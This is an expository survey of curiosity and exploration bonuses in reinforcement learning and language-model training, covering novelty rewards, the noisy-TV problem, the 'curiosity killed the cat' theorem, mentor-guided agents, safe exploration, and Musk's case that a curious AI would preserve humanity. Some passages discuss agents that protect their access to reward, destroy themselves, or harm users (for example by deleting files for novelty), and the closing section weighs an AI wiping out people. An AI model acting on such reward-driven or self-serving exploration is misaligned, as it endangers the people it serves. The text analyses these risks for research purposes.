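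The choice of features matters because prediction errors on raw pixels may come mostly from small, irrelevant details. Pathak and colleagues used inverse-dynamics features, which come from training a network to predict the agent's action from the images before and after a step. These features should therefore describe what the agent can affect. A simpler option is to use a network with fixed random weights.

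Burda and colleagues ran agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They hid the score from the agents. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well at some games just by trying to stay alive. The agents still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% with random features.

Breakout shows how an agent rewarded for prediction errors can score well. Each time the ball knocks bricks out of the wall, it leaves a more complicated pattern. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so the agent has a reason to keep playing. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at laying out challenges that guide a curious player forward. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where the score has little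 to do with novelty or the agent explored poorly, the agents could do worse than random play. The high scores therefore depend partly on how Atari games are designed.

Some of the same researchers then dropped the prediction of consequences. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), a fixed network *f* with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce them:

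bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error should be small for observations like those the second network has trained on and larger for others, so the bonus works as a rough visit count. The paper considers the objection that a powerful enough training method could make the second network match *f* on every input, including inputs the agent has never seen. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the signal does disappear over time as the second network generalises, so the bonus can run out for places the agent has yet to visit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target outputs from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus will converge. The calculation assumes that different states have independent targets, which may not hold for states that look alike.

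### The noisy television

Suppose a maze contains a television that shows a random picture whenever an agent presses a remote control. If the agent is rewarded for prediction errors, it can stay at the television indefinitely. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to Schmidhuber's work in 1991.

Inverse-dynamics features seemed to offer some protection. A flickering screen that the agent cannot influence does not help predict its actions, so the features can leave the screen out. Burda and colleagues therefore gave the agent a remote control for the television. The picture now changed when the agent acted, which made it relevant to the features, but its content was still random. They found that the agent learned much more slowly in a 3D maze with this television than in the same maze without it.

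The bonuses respond differently to the same television. Suppose one television picks from 100 pictures and another never shows the same picture twice. The agent has pressed the remote 10,000 times, and the pictures' features have a variance of 1.

| Bonus per press | 100 pictures | No repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Count, 1/√N | about 0.1 | 1 |
| Prediction error | about 1 | about 1 |
| Random network distillation | near 0 | depends on how well the network generalises |
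| Learning progress | about 0 | about 0 |

An agent with a count-based bonus won't get stuck watching the first television, but it can get stuck watching the second. This is consistent with *How to Stay Curious*, which reports that counting reliably avoids noisy televisions in small grid worlds but isn't feasible in many environments with large numbers of unique states.

The last row of the table is Schmidhuber's own remedy, which rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error over time rather than for the error itself. Prediction error on noise never falls, so the agent gets no reward for observing it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to this idea. The method's weakness is that a hard subject can look like noise at first, because the agent makes no progress on either, and it may leave before it would have started to make progress.

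*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* instead estimates how much of the error comes from noise, so that the agent's reward can exclude that part. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains the features of neighbouring frames to be as similar as possible. The features of a television's random pictures then converge to their average, which is easy to predict. Both methods approximate the separation of noise from model uncertainty that a Bayesian agent gets from its world-models, and both are limited by errors in their networks' estimates.

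### Novelty rewards for language models

Language-model developers have taken up the same ideas. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, list intrinsic motivation among the ways to make a model explore, along with methods such as random sampling, entropy rewards and tree search. The typical task is a mathematics problem whose final answer a program can check. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives an advantage:

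advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the answers in the group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, argue that GRPO makes a model settle on a narrow set of solutions to easy problems. This lowers pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is right. Their remedy is a novelty bonus for correct answers only:

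bonus = 1 − (highest similarity to a remembered answer) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

A small language model turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If all six answers in a group are correct, the model being trained would learn nothing from GRPO alone. With the bonus, an answer with a highest similarity of 0.4 gets an advantage of 0.6, and an answer with a highest similarity of 0.9 gets 0.1.

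When every answer to a problem fails, the second part of ExTra restarts the model from the partial solution it wrote with the lowest average entropy. The method therefore favors unfamiliar answers where the model succeeds, but returns to its more confident partial solutions where it fails. In a test on 600 partial solutions, lower entropy was associated with later success, but the correlation was only 0.23.

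With both parts, the average pass@1 of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 47.1% to 52.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone accounted for gains of 4.0 and 4.2 points. On a second model the gains from the full method were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues also varied the weight of the bonus while keeping the restarts:

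| Weight of the bonus | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

At a weight of 5, the model did worse than with no bonus, even though only correct answers could receive the bonus. The definition of novelty also affected performance. With a bonus for unusual four-word sequences, the model scored 68.2% on pass@16, five points below the default, probably because a model can get this bonus by rewording a solution it already has.

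Novelty in software can be measured by which code runs, which is harder to satisfy with rewording. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) give an agent 1 point whenever its click or keystroke makes an application run code that has not run before in that session. They insist that novelty must be persistent, because otherwise an agent could collect the reward repeatedly by cycling through a few states. Their record of code that has already run therefore survives browser restarts. Actions that are invalid or cause an error earn nothing.

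Tian and colleagues had a large language model explore 86 web applications, kept each episode up to the last step that reached new code, and trained a smaller model to imitate the episodes they kept. In ten applications that were new to it, the trained model reached new code on an average of 20.7 out of 50 steps, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two other open models of similar size. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given its full history, averaged 19.9 with text and 20.9 with screenshots, but processed at least 17 times as many tokens. Code coverage has its own limitation as a measure, since deleting a user's files runs new code just as opening a help page does.

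ExTra does less to prevent its bonus from persisting. It compares an answer with the others in its group and with the six most recent correct answers to the same problem, so a model that rotated through enough different solutions could keep earning the bonus. This may do no harm, since Hu and colleagues want the model to keep several solutions in use, but the bonus would then act as a standing reward for variety.

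A novelty bonus does not always help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. One version got 1 point for a correct answer. Another also got 0.1 points if it retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved. The researchers then gave each version 64 attempts at 100 questions that require two linked searches.

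| Model | Questions solved | Gained over the untrained model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77 | – | – |
| Trained on correct answers, 1,000 steps | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Trained with the novelty bonus, 700 steps | 78 | 4 | 3 |

A computer memory conflict had cut the second run short, and Zhai and colleagues call the comparison indicative. The shorter training could explain the whole difference, since the model trained without the bonus had also solved only 78 questions at step 850. The bonus may also have had little room to help, because the untrained model already produced about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question.

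This bonus has another problem. Suppose all eight attempts at a question fail and only one retrieves an unusual set of documents. The rewards are then 0.1 and seven zeros, and the standard GRPO formula turns the 0.1 into an advantage of about 2.6. A single correct answer among eight would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. On questions the model cannot yet answer, a bonus meant to be small would thus provide all of the training signal. ExTra avoids this by adding its bonus after the division and withholding it from wrong answers.

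Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) note in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. To encourage variety, they instead train the model directly on the chance that at least one of K answers is right. A correct answer then adds something only if the other K − 1 are wrong. With K = 8, the chance that the other seven are wrong is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 70% for one it solves 5% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on rare successes without measuring novelty, and variety has value only as a means to a correct answer. Their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another, compared with an earlier method of this kind.

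### Four differences from a knowledge term

An exploration bonus and a knowledge term can have the same formula, but they differ in how the number changes over time and how the agent responds.

| | Exploration bonus | Knowledge term in the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fade? | Usually, but a prediction-error bonus for noise does not | Information gain usually does; surprise from noise does not |
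| Does the agent plan to earn it? | Not under UCB1, but yes if the learner treats it as reward | Yes |
| Does it change which policy is finally best? | Not if it falls to zero everywhere | Yes, for as long as some option still pays it |
| Can it survive training? | Payment stops, but a habit or preference may remain | Yes, if the trained agent has this utility function |

A count bonus fades as the agent revisits a state, whether or not it learns anything there, whereas information gain fades as the agent's beliefs settle. Information gain rises again whenever the agent encounters something about which its world-models make different predictions. An agent with an information-gain term can therefore seem to have finished exploring and then start again in a new place.

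UCB1 adds the bonus to the immediate choice and does not plan for later ones. An agent using it would not cross a familiar room to reach an unfamiliar one unless crossing the room also earned a bonus. Deep reinforcement learning usually treats the bonus as a reward to plan for. In *When should agents explore?* (2021), for example, part of the network learns to predict future novelty rewards, using the same discount factor as for the game score, 0.997 per step. A bonus 100 steps away keeps 74% of its value. Such planning explains why the agent in Breakout avoided losing. During training, an agent that plans this way behaves much like one with a knowledge term in its utility function, including by protecting its access to new experience.

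Even then, the two differ in how they estimate future reward. A Bayesian knowledge-seeker can calculate how much less it will learn from a second look, while a network that has learned to expect a bonus relies on past bonuses, and the bonus may have shrunk since. Burda and colleagues describe this instability in the reward as unavoidable, because what was new becomes familiar.

The coin lever yields 0.1 less reward on average than the known lever, but an agent that gets 0.2 for each bit of surprise will always prefer it. With a count bonus of 0.2/√n, the coin lever's bonus drops to 0.1 after four pulls and no longer outweighs the difference, so the agent returns to the known lever permanently. A prediction-error bonus behaves like the count bonus on the untried lever and like the surprise term on the coin lever, so its effect on the final policy depends on how noisy the environment is.

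**Survival after training.** The training program calculates the bonus, and a deployed model can run without that program. But the model's weights may retain a tendency that the bonus produced. The closest thing to evidence here is the model of Tian and colleagues. It kept reaching new code in unfamiliar applications although it received no reward for doing so, and its memory of earlier steps held only observations and actions, with no scores. But exploring was its whole task, and they did not report how it explored before training. The result is equally consistent with a learned skill and a preference. To distinguish the two, someone would have to give a trained model an ordinary task and see whether it sacrifices some success to look at something new. None of the studies by Tian, Hu, Zhai and their colleagues included such a test.

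### Agents that maximise the bonus perfectly

Viteri and colleagues study agents whose only reward is for exploration. They work out the policies that maximise each such reward exactly, so their results don't depend on how well an agent learns.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the display stays active and shows a digit the agent controls and a random colour after each button press, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode. It assigns a probability of ½ to the alarm never ringing, ¼ to it ringing at the first opportunity, ⅛ to it ringing at the second, and so on.

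Viteri and colleagues compare policies by asking whether the record from one could replace the record from another. An agent that inspected can fake a record of playing by copying the alarm signals and tossing coins for the colours, but an agent that played has no way to produce the inspection report, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or never ring. If the agent inspects with probability *s*, its worst-case error on the report is (1 − s)/2, however long it waits. An agent that never inspects has an error of ½, the same as guessing.

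The Shannon agent, which values surprise, always chooses to play. Its expected surprise over the first three steps, in bits, is:

| Step | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 |
| First display step | 0 | 1 |
| First alarm step | 0.5 | 0.81 |

At startup, both modes yield 2 bits. An agent that inspects gets one bit telling it whether the alarm will ring and one bit from a random colour, while an agent that plays gets two bits of noise. The display then adds a bit of noise at every other step. Playing also yields more surprise at the alarm steps, and therefore more utility, because the agent has not learned whether the alarm will ring. Viteri and colleagues prove that the Shannon and Square agents both skip inspection for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so making them more patient does not lead them to inspect.

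The count bonus also favours play over inspection. After inspection, the display shows the same blank reading at every step and the bonus for it keeps shrinking, whereas play spreads visits over several readings, so their bonuses shrink more slowly. The paper's bounds put the total bonus over 10,000 steps at no more than 202 for inspecting and at least 278 for playing. If the agent plans for 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips inspection. Over an infinite horizon, the bonus no longer ranks policies, because every policy has an infinite total and a long-run average of zero. Empowerment favours play too, because the agent can control a live display.

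A reward for information gain makes the agent inspect, for any finite horizon and any discount factor below 1. So does a reward for the squared change in the agent's probabilities, which Viteri and colleagues call the Brier reward. But if the agent plans for an endless future without discounting, all policies earn the same 2 bits, the entropy of its prior, because an agent that only listens also becomes almost certain eventually.

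The harm from skipping inspection looks smaller on average than in the worst case. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that never inspected assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to the alarm ever ringing, and if its prior was right, it has lost little. Viteri and colleagues use the worst case because exploration should serve any later purpose, including one that depends on the rare late alarm.

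Another of their examples does not depend on this choice. The agent must learn four random bits. One action reveals all four at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Without discounting, four ways of measuring a change in belief give these totals:

| Reward for each change in belief | All four at once | Three in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
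| Brier (squared changes) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards both come from Orseau and colleagues' work on knowledge-seeking agents, and both favour learning less over more steps. Expected information gain avoids this because the gains from each step add up to the total gain. A designer who replaced it with a similar-looking measure of belief change could give the agent a reason to spread its learning over more steps and learn less overall.

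Three other rewards each fail in a different small environment. The first is for randomness in the agent's actions and their outcomes. The agent can either read an unknown bit, which leads to one predictable state, or take a noisy action, which leads to one of two other states. The reward is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time. The second reward, for visiting states evenly, makes the agent skip the informative action altogether. The third, for learning skills that an observer could tell apart, leads the agent to take the informative action at most half the time.

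Viteri and colleagues also prove that if the agent considers finitely many worlds and gives each a positive probability, undiscounted information gain and the Brier reward both rise with every strict improvement in exploration. For other cases, they construct a score that rates a policy directly by how well its record could replace others, but they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every computable policy. In 22 small test problems, a simplified version of the score beat the Brier reward in 18 and lost in two. However, it lost in 15 to a policy that minimised the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins over the Brier reward, so the case for replacing this simpler reward in practice is still weak.

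These failures matter less when a researcher uses the bonus only in training. A learner can't change modes within a run, but over thousands of runs it will probably choose to inspect in some, and the researcher can keep those records. Viteri and colleagues therefore make no claim about what an agent learns during training. An agent with a lasting preference for surprise would choose the display if it could start the machine only once.

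## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that starts the alarm machine in play mode can never go back and inspect it. The guarantees for most exploration methods don't cover permanent choices like this one, because they assume an ergodic environment. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Roughly speaking, this means the agent can eventually recover from any mistake.

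Ergodicity limits how much reward an agent can lose through a mistake. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always return to its earlier state within about 100 steps. It then loses at most about 100 in total reward from a bad choice. If it tries 1,000 unfamiliar actions once each, it loses at most about 100,000, which is only 0.0001 per step over a billion steps. An algorithm can therefore simply favour whatever it has tried least, as a count bonus does. Without ergodicity, the agent can lose all its future reward through a single bad choice, no matter how many steps remain.

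Moldovan and Abbeel argue that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover on its own from a crash, and most physical systems would break before exploring much.

In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use "ergodicity" for a related property of rewards, that the average over many runs equals the average over one endless run. In their example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route yields about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. The example is a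 stronger argument against maximising the average per trip than against maximising expected utility. A robot that knows the risk and maximises its expected total takes the safe route whenever at least 11 more trips would follow. An exploring agent is in a worse position because it doesn't yet know the risk.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in this problem without further assumptions. Some researchers have assumed that the agent can recover from every error, while others have given it prior knowledge or let it ask for help. Plaut and colleagues treat asymptotic optimality as an implicit form of the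 assumption that errors are recoverable, because an agent in Hell meets that criterion whatever it does.

### The "curiosity killed the cat" theorem

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that requiring an agent to be asymptotically optimal can lead to its destruction, even though this standard forgives past errors.

They make one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. Under this assumption, the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of getting the maximum reward at every step from then on. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not get it at nearly every step that matters under its discounting.

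The theorem also depends on a precise definition of when an event remains possible. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and, each time, the same plan of *k* steps would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. If no situation, plan and ε meet this condition, the event has become inaccessible.

If the No Heaven assumption holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

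Adding a red lever to the earlier example shows how the proof works. The known lever still gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. The red lever gives no reward and has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. Suppose the agent pulls the red lever *n* times and then never again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent pulls the red lever for the (*n* + 1)th time, after which every reward is 1. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments until that pull, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes the pull. In the second environment, its value therefore stays at 0.6 when it could be 1. But the second environment is computable, and a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must approach the best value in every computable environment, so such an agent can never stop pulling the red lever for good.

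Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the general version the Try Everything Lemma. Under this lemma, the agent must carry out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often from any recognisable situation that recurs forever. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls of the red lever and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, and its chance of surviving an endless series is zero.

The theorem does not depend on how destruction is defined. It could mean that the agent receives zero reward forever, or that its actions no longer affect what it observes. The same proof applies to any other event the agent could cause, such as breaking a vase.

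The paper calls an agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible before it happens. An advanced agent that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would usually have lost much of its power to act. The paper compares it to a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen can be dangerous. The label doesn't always fit, because an agent that kept making backup copies until no plan had a lasting chance of destroying it would also meet the formal definition.

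A weakly asymptotically optimal agent, whose gap has to vanish only on average, does slightly better. For it, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that the steps at which the agent could cause the event no longer make up a fixed share of all steps. If the red lever were within reach only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a strongly optimal agent would still have to keep pulling it, but a weakly optimal one could leave it alone. If the lever is always within reach, both agents pull it until it destroys them. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq (an earlier strongly optimal agent designed by Cohen and colleagues) all try everything in this way, even where the No Heaven assumption is false.

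### Which agents escape it

The proof works only because the agent has to allow for the second environment. A guarantee for every computable environment must cover worlds that change without warning after exactly 1,000 pulls of a lever. A designer who needs success only in a narrower class can leave such worlds out, and then the proof fails. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents, for example, have their guarantee only for finite classes. The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Nor does the theorem give a time limit, so an agent could survive for a million years without contradicting it.

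Readers raised some of these points in a forum thread, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, where Cohen presented the result. One asked why designers should not simply use a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward by its own beliefs. Cohen agreed that such an agent handles the trade-off between learning and staying safe less badly. But how much it explores depends entirely on its prior, so there is no guarantee that it will strike the right balance. Cohen argued that if people can steer the agent towards situations where the trade-off is less severe, designers might as well use that help.

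The paper calls this "parenting". Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the time parents stop doing this, the child should recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

Another reader objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this. More realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between risking destruction and giving up knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it. The paper gives the example of one of its authors, who wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

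The reader's objection is valid against the theorem, since an agent with an informative prior need not do well in worlds it considers absurd. Cohen's reply defends the broader claim that any explorer must accept either some danger or some ignorance. That claim is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

A reader in the thread also concluded that even weak optimality is too strong a requirement, and wanted a weaker guarantee that would not reduce to maximising expected utility. Cohen had no good answer except the guarantee for an agent called Mentee. The reader suggested judging an agent against the best of a limited set of algorithms, but could not find a suitable set, because the obvious candidates, such as all algorithms that run in a reasonable time, include one that picks the best answer by luck.

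### Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed Mentee not to explore on its own. At most steps it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. At the remaining steps a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon, chooses the action. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designer has to trust the mentor not to cause the outcomes the designer most wants to avoid.

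Mentee keeps two sets of probabilities, one over environments and one over policies that the mentor might be following. The probability that it defers to the mentor at a given step is

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V(m, k)}

Here *m* is the length of a possible stretch of mentoring, which is at least one step, and *k* runs from 0 to *m* − 1. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain about the environment and the mentor if the mentor acted for *m* consecutive steps. The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1. If η is 0.1, Mentee defers on about one step in ten when it expects every step of mentoring to yield 1 bit, and on one in a thousand when it expects 0.01 bits per step.

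The terms for earlier steps are included because the agent can learn some things only from several actions in a row. Once a long sequence of actions looks worthwhile, these terms keep the probability of asking the mentor high enough that the mentor has a real chance of completing the sequence.

Inq uses almost the same formula, but it explores by following a knowledge-seeking agent's policy, so it goes wherever it expects to learn most, while Mentee learns only from places the mentor chooses to go. Information gain determines when Mentee asks the mentor, but Mentee's utility function contains only reward, so it has no reason to give up reward to learn.

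Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove two guarantees, provided that Mentee looks only a bounded distance ahead and that its priors have finite entropy and include the true environment and the mentor's true policy:

- The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, with probability 1.
- The value of Mentee's policy eventually comes at least as close as one likes to the value of the mentor's policy, and may exceed it.

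Both rest on the fact that an agent with a finite-entropy prior has only a finite amount to learn. If Mentee kept asking the mentor for help with some fixed probability, its total information gain would be infinite, which is impossible. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it correctly predicts what would happen if the mentor took over. If it were earning less reward than the mentor would, it would notice and change its behaviour.

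Like asymptotic optimality, the second guarantee covers only what happens from Mentee's current situation onward, so it still holds if Mentee has entered a trap. The paper acknowledges that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward without asking anyone.

The researchers tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 maze like the one used for the knowledge-seeking agents, but with traps. A dispenser at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The agents began with a uniform prior over whether each cell was empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. They again planned six steps ahead, but now simulated 1,200 futures before each move. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved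 at random.

Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it returned to dispensers while the mentor wandered. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps, and this share fell slowly. It was also slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

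The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. It does show that a mentor whose only skill is avoiding traps can be enough. The experiment had no agent that asked the same mentor at random or on a fixed schedule, so it cannot show how much the formula for β contributes.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) extend the work on mentors in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking its mentor at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when there is no danger, the agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor.

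Plaut and colleagues extended this positive result in 2025 to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Their agent usually takes an action without asking if it has seen the mentor take that action in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise it asks the mentor what to do. They define regret as the difference between the mentor's and the agent's total rewards when both start from the same state. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore has almost the worst possible regret, though this failure would not violate Mentee's guarantee.

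The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, but it does need to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and similar states must really call for similar actions. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem, as the paper says. In a state space with *n* dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow with the number of steps *T* roughly as

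T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent would ask the mentor about 32,000 questions in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten. The rate of asking goes to zero, but with realistic inputs the mentor would have to answer many questions for a very long time.

### Exploring within safety constraints

Without a mentor, an agent needs to know something about the danger in advance. Research on safe exploration usually separates the reward from a safety constraint, such as a limit on collisions, and requires the agent to respect the constraint while still learning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that stopping the interaction just before an unsafe state isn't enough. A car a metre from a wall at full speed has not yet violated the constraint, but no policy can prevent the crash. Every policy the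 agent tries must therefore keep it safe indefinitely.

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to get home. A policy meets their standard if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a single return policy would bring it back with at least a chosen probability, say 0.8. Requiring a single return policy matters when the agent is unsure which world-model is correct. Suppose the way back from a room is on the left in one world-model and on the right in another, both are equally likely, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way home exists, but the agent would find it only half the time, so it should not enter. Checking whether any policy meets the standard is NP-hard in general, so the method imposes a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. Within that limit, the agent may pursue almost any exploration bonus. It needs a prior that connects different states, because it must learn about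 dangerous places before it visits them.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of policies that the agent already knows to be safe, on the grounds that ensuring safety without any prior knowledge is unrealistic. The agent first ignores the task and explores where its model is uncertain, using only policies in the safe set. As it learns, fewer world-models remain plausible, and it can add a policy to the set once it can show that the policy's safety cost stays within the limit even under the worst of those models. When the set is large enough, the agent turns to the task. Ordinary optimism would not serve the same purpose, because it directs the agent to where reward may be high rather than to the evidence that would prove a better policy safe.

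SOOPER, an algorithm from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combines the two stages and adds a cautious fallback policy. Before each action, the agent checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ · (pessimistic cost of the action, followed by the fallback) < budget

where γᵗ discounts for delay. Leaving the discount aside, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. If the pessimistic estimate is 3, the agent goes ahead. If it is 5, the fallback policy takes over.

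During planning, the algorithm adds its measure of model uncertainty to the reward, so the agent prefers actions it can learn from. During the safety check, it adds the same measure to the safety cost, so the fallback takes over sooner where the agent knows little. The check overrides the planner, so curiosity affects only the choice among actions that pass the check. A single weighted sum of bonus and penalty could not limit curiosity in this way, because a large enough bonus would outweigh any fixed penalty.

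Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode while the agent's average shortfall from the best safe policy goes to zero. They also ran SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car came to earn about twice the reward of its starting policy and kept to the constraint throughout.

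The proof assumes a good deal of prior knowledge. The fallback must be safe under every world-model the agent considers plausible at the start, and the true dynamics must lie within the agent's error bounds. The designer must also know how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change between similar states. In practice, the agent estimated its uncertainty from disagreement among a group of neural networks, so the proof applies only as far as that estimate is sound. The constraint limits only expected cost, so a single run may exceed the budget.

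Other methods from 2026 ask for different things:

- *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a technique that redirects each action so that the system moves only in directions the constraints allow. It requires formulas for both the constraints and the system's dynamics, so the agent has only the task left to learn.
- *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) starts from a region known to be safe. The agent must remain able to return there even if a random disturbance knocks it off its path once.
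- *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) promises safety in every episode and a nearly optimal policy after finitely many, on much the same assumptions as ActSafe.
- *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers agents that learn what to do from people's judgements. With high probability, every policy tried keeps a margin from every constraint. This includes the first one, so training has to begin from a policy that is already safe.
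- *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows limited violations during an initial estimation phase and none afterwards. That may suit a machine that can stand some wear, but it is no help if the first violation destroys the agent.

ActSafe and SOOPER avoid the destruction or incapacitation that an asymptotically optimal agent eventually faces because they do not promise the best result in every computable environment. They assume that the dynamics stay the same and vary smoothly, which rules out a lever that leads to heaven only on the 1,001st pull. Smoothness also lets the agent judge an untried action by similar ones it has tried. If the real environment changes more abruptly than the assumed bounds allow, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may discover this only by making an irreversible mistake.

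Both methods also rely on resetting the agent to a starting state after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to explore safely in a single run without resets, which is the setting of the "curiosity killed the cat" theorem.

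## What an AI that valued knowledge for itself would do to people

Exploration can harm people as well as the agent. But some prominent figures in AI have argued that an AI that valued knowledge for its own sake would look after people, because people are worth studying. Elon Musk has made this argument for xAI, the company behind the Grok models. When xAI launched in July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying its AI's purpose would be "just trying to understand the universe".

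### Why a curious AI might keep people

Musk argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would favour humanity, since a world with people in it is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. The writer Scott Alexander quoted and criticised the argument within days, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

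Musk repeated the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 and added some steps. He argued that an AI has to be curious and has to exist to understand the universe, so it should want more intelligence, of more kinds, lasting for longer. A curious AI would also want to see how humanity develops. If it wiped people out, it would gain the resources for a few more robots, nearly identical to those it already had, but lose the information that humanity holds.

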